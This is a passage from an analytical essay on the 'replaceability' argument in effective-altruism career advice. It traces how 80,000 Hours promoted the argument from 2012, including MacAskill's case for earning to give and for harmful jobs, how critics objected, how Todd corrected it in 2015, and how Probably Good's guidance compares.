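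For a junior researcher, "someone else would do it" may therefore be close to the truth. Suppose the chance of filling the post is 0.95, R is 90 and F is only 5, because the runner-up has few other places to go. D is then 100 − 85.5 − 50 + 4.75, or about −31, almost the same as the uncorrected −30. For a senior researcher, the chance might be 0.4, with R at 60 and F at 25, which gives D = 100 − 24 − 50 + 10 = 36. These inputs are invented, but the difference between the two cases is consistent with the interviews. A senior researcher who supervises others may also create places for juniors, which would raise V.

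## How 80,000 Hours argued for replaceability and then corrected itself

Replaceability was one of the main ideas 80,000 Hours promoted when it started in 2012. In its early posts, 80,000 Hours used it to question careers usually considered ethical, recommend earning to give, and partly defend taking harmful jobs. But in 2020, Todd told people to mostly ignore replaceability.

### "Almost zero"

Todd made the basic argument in *Just what is making a difference*, which he wrote by March 2012 and which 80,000 Hours now marks as out of date. He asked readers to imagine a car crash that seriously injures their mother. Paramedics arrive, but the reader pushes them aside and gives first aid. The mother survives with permanent spinal damage. The reader has directly saved her life, but the difference they made is the spinal damage, because the paramedics would have brought her to a full recovery.

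Todd then argued that competition to become a doctor, aid worker or campaigner is so strong that the next candidate would be almost as good. He concluded that the difference most people would make by taking one of these careers is "almost zero".

The crash example doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the reader is worse at first aid than the paramedics, while someone who wins a competitive job is probably a little better than the runner-up. Todd also ignored jobs that would otherwise stay empty and the work the runner-up would do elsewhere.

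In April 2012, jefftk illustrated the same argument with numbers on his own blog. A surgeon who performs two life-saving operations a week from age 25 to 70 saves about 4,000 people. If her replacement would also save 4,000, she adds nothing. If she is unusually good and saves 4,400, she adds 400, and if she saves only 3,600, 400 people die because she took the job. He warned that people tend to overrate their own abilities.

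He also calculated that a donor would have to give $200,000 a year for forty years to save 4,000 lives through GiveWell's top charity at the time, or $2,000 per life. At that price, a donor could match the unusually good surgeon's 400 extra lives by giving $20,000 a year, which a well-paid professional might be able to afford. This is why the argument so often led to earning to give.

The replaceability argument also favoured work on neglected problems. 80,000 Hours' *The Road Less Travelled* (2012) gives the example of tropical diseases that rarely affect westerners and usually don't kill. Drug companies were giving the treatments away, and distributing them cost 50p per person per year. This is a good argument, but it concerns marginal impact rather than replaceability, since a neglected field can still have plenty of applicants for its junior posts.

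### The case for earning to give

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who was president of 80,000 Hours, gave the fullest version of the case in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He describes Sophie, a graduate who could work as a doctor for a charity on $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 elsewhere and donate two-thirds of it, which would also leave her $50,000 to live on.

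If Sophie would save ten lives a week at the charity and her replacement would save nine, her taking the job saves only one more life a week. In the high-paying job, whoever replaced her would probably donate very little, so almost none of the money she gives would have been donated without her. MacAskill adds that her donations could pay for two charity workers, that she could choose the most effective charities, and that she could switch causes more easily than someone who had built a career in one of them.

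He guesses that a typical graduate would do 40 times as much good by donating as by working at a charity. The donations would pay for two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective, and half the benefit of the graduate's own charity work would have happened anyway, so the ratio is 2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40.

Replaceability contributes only a factor of two to this result. The larger factor of ten comes from comparing a donor who picks the best charities with a worker who doesn't. If Sophie could work at one of the best charities, the advantage of donating would fall from 40 times to four. If that charity had no other suitable candidate, the advantage would fall to two. The two workers she funds would also have done something else with their time, and if that was worth half as much as their new work, the advantage would disappear. Her donations could still do more good than her labour, but that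 depends on how short of money the best charities are.

### Harmful jobs

In *The replaceability effect*, published by 80,000 Hours in March 2012, Sebastian Farquhar considered whether donors should take well-paid jobs that do harm. The article supposes that investment banking is harmful and that a new banker plans to give away half their income. If they turned the job down, someone else would take it, and much of the harm would happen regardless. The replacement would probably care less about ethics and donate far less. Farquhar put average giving among the top fifth of spenders at about 0.4 per cent of their spending.

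He didn't claim that the harm disappears. He thought a person should take such a job only if they could do something pretty good with it, and he left open whether anyone should weigh consequences this way. He more readily dismissed the worry that becoming a banker signals approval of banking, because he thought one person's choice of job would influence few others.

MacAskill went further and argued that it is often better to earn to give in a morally controversial career than in a less lucrative but innocuous one. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and causes no more carbon emissions than her replacement would have. Her donations then help people without her choice of job leaving anyone worse off. Other jobs, such as speculating on wheat, change who gets hurt and can disrupt the livelihoods of the global poor. MacAskill defended wheat speculation on the grounds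 that the trader foresees the harm but doesn't intend it, and that the donations do much more good than the trading does harm. He excluded "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing and drug dealing.

MacAskill's main historical example was Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. But Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. An engineer who wants a high salary usually has to be good at the job, and in a harmful industry that may mean doing more harm than the next candidate. MacAskill's argument allows for that possibility in principle, but he saw no reason to expect it of Sophie. He also recognised that donors might burn out, fail to get a lucrative job, or absorb their colleagues' values and stop giving. He suggested that they try the work for a year or two and announce their pledges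 publicly.

80,000 Hours' undated page *The difference between true and tangible impact* is more guarded. The page says that someone who makes a harmful industry less harmful than it would otherwise have been has a positive impact, but it doesn't claim that this is the best course.

### Early objections

In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Ben Kuhn objected to using replaceability to defend unethical jobs. He pointed out that anyone who joins a firm that practises threshold hiring adds to its staff, so a harmful firm can do more harm. Todd replied in a comment that 80,000 Hours had "never said" that a person's direct impact in a harmful career was zero, and had claimed only that people's true impact is typically less than it appears.

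Todd's denial fits Farquhar's post, in which Farquhar says plainly that some harm remains. The second part of Todd's reply is harder to accept, because in an early post he had written "almost zero" about ethical careers, a much stronger claim than "less than it appears".

80,000 Hours then commissioned a closer look at how many extra jobs appear when one more person enters a field. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) concludes that the answer lies between zero and one and varies widely:

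- In professions that cap their numbers, such as British barristers, it is close to zero.
- In banking and consultancy it is probably below a half, because workers can easily move to other industries when pay falls.
- In charities it is perhaps between a half and one.
- At a specialised employer such as GiveWell it is close to one.

These are informed guesses, since economists have few estimates for individual industries. Still, the ranking counts against the early argument, which treated charity workers as especially replaceable. Both arguments start from the fact that many people badly want to work for charities. Todd inferred from this that someone else would always take the job. In the economic model, people who love the work stay when an extra worker pushes pay down slightly, and the lower pay lets charities hire more staff. But this works only if pay falls. If a charity offers a fixed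 salary and already has a hundred good applicants, another applicant probably won't lead it to create another post, so the estimate of "between a half and one" looks too high for the most popular charity jobs.

### The 2015 correction

Todd published 80,000 Hours' correction, *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, in July 2015. He still thought the argument was good in principle but doubted how relevant it was to real career choices, and he described two ways people misused it. Some dismissed the harm they would do in a job because someone else would do it anyway. Others decided for the same reason that they would achieve little at a high-impact nonprofit.

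Both groups had reasoned that because a job's impact is less than it looks, it must be near zero. But if a surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations and her true impact is half what it appears, she still saves 50 people. Likewise, half of a great harm is still a great harm. Todd argued that people rarely know what fraction of the apparent impact is real, because the post might otherwise have stayed empty, candidates differ, and anyone displaced can do other work.

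For a harmful job, some of these corrections increase the estimate of how much harm the worker adds. Suppose a worker would do 100 units of harm and their replacement would do 80. If someone else would certainly fill the post, the worker adds 20 units. If the chance of that is only 0.7, the worker adds 100 − (0.7 × 80) = 44 units on average. An applicant who considers the chance that a charity job would go unfilled has to do the same for a harmful job.

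Todd also gave moral reasons against harmful jobs. Most moral theories that don't judge acts purely by their consequences forbid harming someone even if they would be harmed anyway. For example, it is wrong to shoot a man even if a hitman is about to shoot him. Harmful work can also damage a person's character and reputation, or encourage others to do the same.

The hitman example shows that "someone else would do it" is not an excuse by itself. It doesn't settle the case MacAskill had defended, because shooting the man early helps nobody, while Sophie's donations save lives. MacAskill compared Sophie to a man who can save 19 prisoners by killing one who would die anyway. People who think this killing is permissible may accept MacAskill's argument, at least where the harm would have happened regardless. Todd's point about encouraging others applies even to them, and it reverses Farquhar's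 view that hardly anyone would be influenced.

It was also a change of emphasis for Todd. In his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), Todd argued that the consequences of the work usually determine which career is ethically preferable, and that they often outweigh moral constraints and bad signals. He also rejected the simple comparison with one replacement because it leaves out the displacement chain. So Todd had a more careful analysis in the year 80,000 Hours began, but some of its public posts still used the simple comparison.

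He explained that 80,000 Hours had faced a dilemma, because many people were judging careers only by the direct good they did, but the full alternative was hard to explain. 80,000 Hours could leave them with a weaker idea that was sometimes more accurate, or give them a stronger one that sometimes misled them. Looking back, he thought it might have been better not to draw attention to replaceability. He admitted that 80,000 Hours had at times suggested that direct impact is typically near zero and had used this to partially defend potentially harmful jobs.

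Todd apologised on behalf of himself and his colleagues. They had known that people were misusing the idea and had been slow to say so, partly because he wanted to write a fuller analysis first. He worried that they had put some people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours, but he didn't estimate how many.

He still defended the distinction between direct and counterfactual impact. He also still thought replaceability supported earning to give, because few people donate 30 per cent or more of their income, so a replacement very likely wouldn't have made those donations. But he now called this a relatively weak argument for earning to give. He preferred four other arguments: some people are unusually good at making money, donors can move their money to whichever cause is most pressing, there is good research on where to give, and well-paid jobs often build career capital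 (skills, contacts and credentials that help someone later).

MacAskill retreated further. According to the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, he admitted that promoting earning to give so heavily had been "a marketing strategy" and said that only a small proportion of people should do it. 80,000 Hours still recommends it to some people, and its *Earning to give* features a software engineer and his wife who have donated about $2 million over 13 years.

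### The current advice

80,000 Hours' current article on counterfactuals still uses the paramedics example, but the injured person is now a stranger. Its main advice is to prefer neglected issues, careers and strategies, where someone else is less likely to have done the same thing soon anyway. People in ordinary jobs can also make themselves harder to replace by using their positions differently. For example, a journalist might spend 10 per cent of their time on important subjects that a colleague wouldn't cover.

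The article also notes that it can be worth taking a job that someone else would do equally well, because this frees that person for other work. In the early version of the argument, taking such a job was worth almost nothing. In the formula from the worked case, D = F − A if V and R are equal and someone else would certainly fill the post. The applicant should then take the job if the other person's alternative work is worth more than the applicant's own alternative.

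80,000 Hours is less careful in another example, about a personal assistant. It says that an assistant who saves a researcher an extra 10 per cent of their time has 10 per cent as much impact as the researcher. That is the assistant's counterfactual impact only if the person hired instead would have saved none of that time. If that person would have saved 8 per cent, the assistant's counterfactual impact is 2 per cent of the researcher's impact.

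Replaceability now has a small place in 80,000 Hours' work. The organisation has tagged nine items in its archive "replaceability", the latest from November 2020, compared with 321 for personal fit. This measure is crude because the tag misses some relevant articles, but it fits the advice Todd gave in 2015. Todd still uses the best-known example, arguing in EconTalk's *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* that doctors have a smaller impact than people might think.

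### Comparison with Probably Good

Probably Good has called 80,000 Hours an inspiration and a huge help in its creation, and says the two organizations have the same goal but different emphases and approaches. The table compares 80,000 Hours' early posts and later advice with Christians for Impact's adaptation of Probably Good's page on counterfactual impact.

| | 80,000 Hours in 2012 | 80,000 Hours from 2015 | Christians for Impact, adapting Probably Good |
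|---|---|---|---|
| Weight given to replaceability | A central reason to avoid many "ethical" careers | Highly uncertain and usually less important than fit or the organisation's work | One important consideration among several |
| Doctors | An example of a competitive career | An example of a crowded field | Lewis's fall from 90 lives to 25 |
| Earning to give | A leading application of the idea | Still defended, mainly for other reasons | Not mentioned |
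| Harmful jobs | Less harmful than they appear | The harm still counts | Not mentioned |
| Empty posts | Assumes that someone else takes the job | The employer may find nobody at the same salary | Only implied by the doctor example |
| Displacement | Mentioned, but treated as small | A possible reason to take a job | Not mentioned |
| When the answer is unclear | Do something that wouldn't otherwise happen | Ask the employer, or rely on fit, career capital and the organisation's work | Use counterfactuals only where they are clear and significant |

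Probably Good's guidance appears more cautious than 80,000 Hours' early posts. Its soup kitchen example is about one arbitrarily chosen volunteer, while Todd drew a similar conclusion about most people in competitive ethical careers. Probably Good also advises doctors who want to stay in clinical work, whereas 80,000 Hours said in 2012 that it was sceptical of many conventional ethical careers.

The 2015 post is more explicit than the adaptation about how the argument goes wrong. The adaptation warns readers that they may overestimate their impact if they forget that someone could replace them, but not that they may underestimate it if they assume someone always will. It also doesn't tell people considering a harmful job that the soup kitchen reasoning is no excuse. Some omissions are reasonable in a five-minute introduction, but these are the two mistakes 80,000 Hours had to apologise for.

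Todd's advice for unclear cases is also easier to follow than the "clear and significant" test, which is sensible but may leave a reader unsure whether a particular job passes. Todd told people to ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them, or else to judge the job on other grounds. He said that concluding that replaceability makes a job nearly worthless requires detailed analysis, such as 80,000 Hours' study of doctors.
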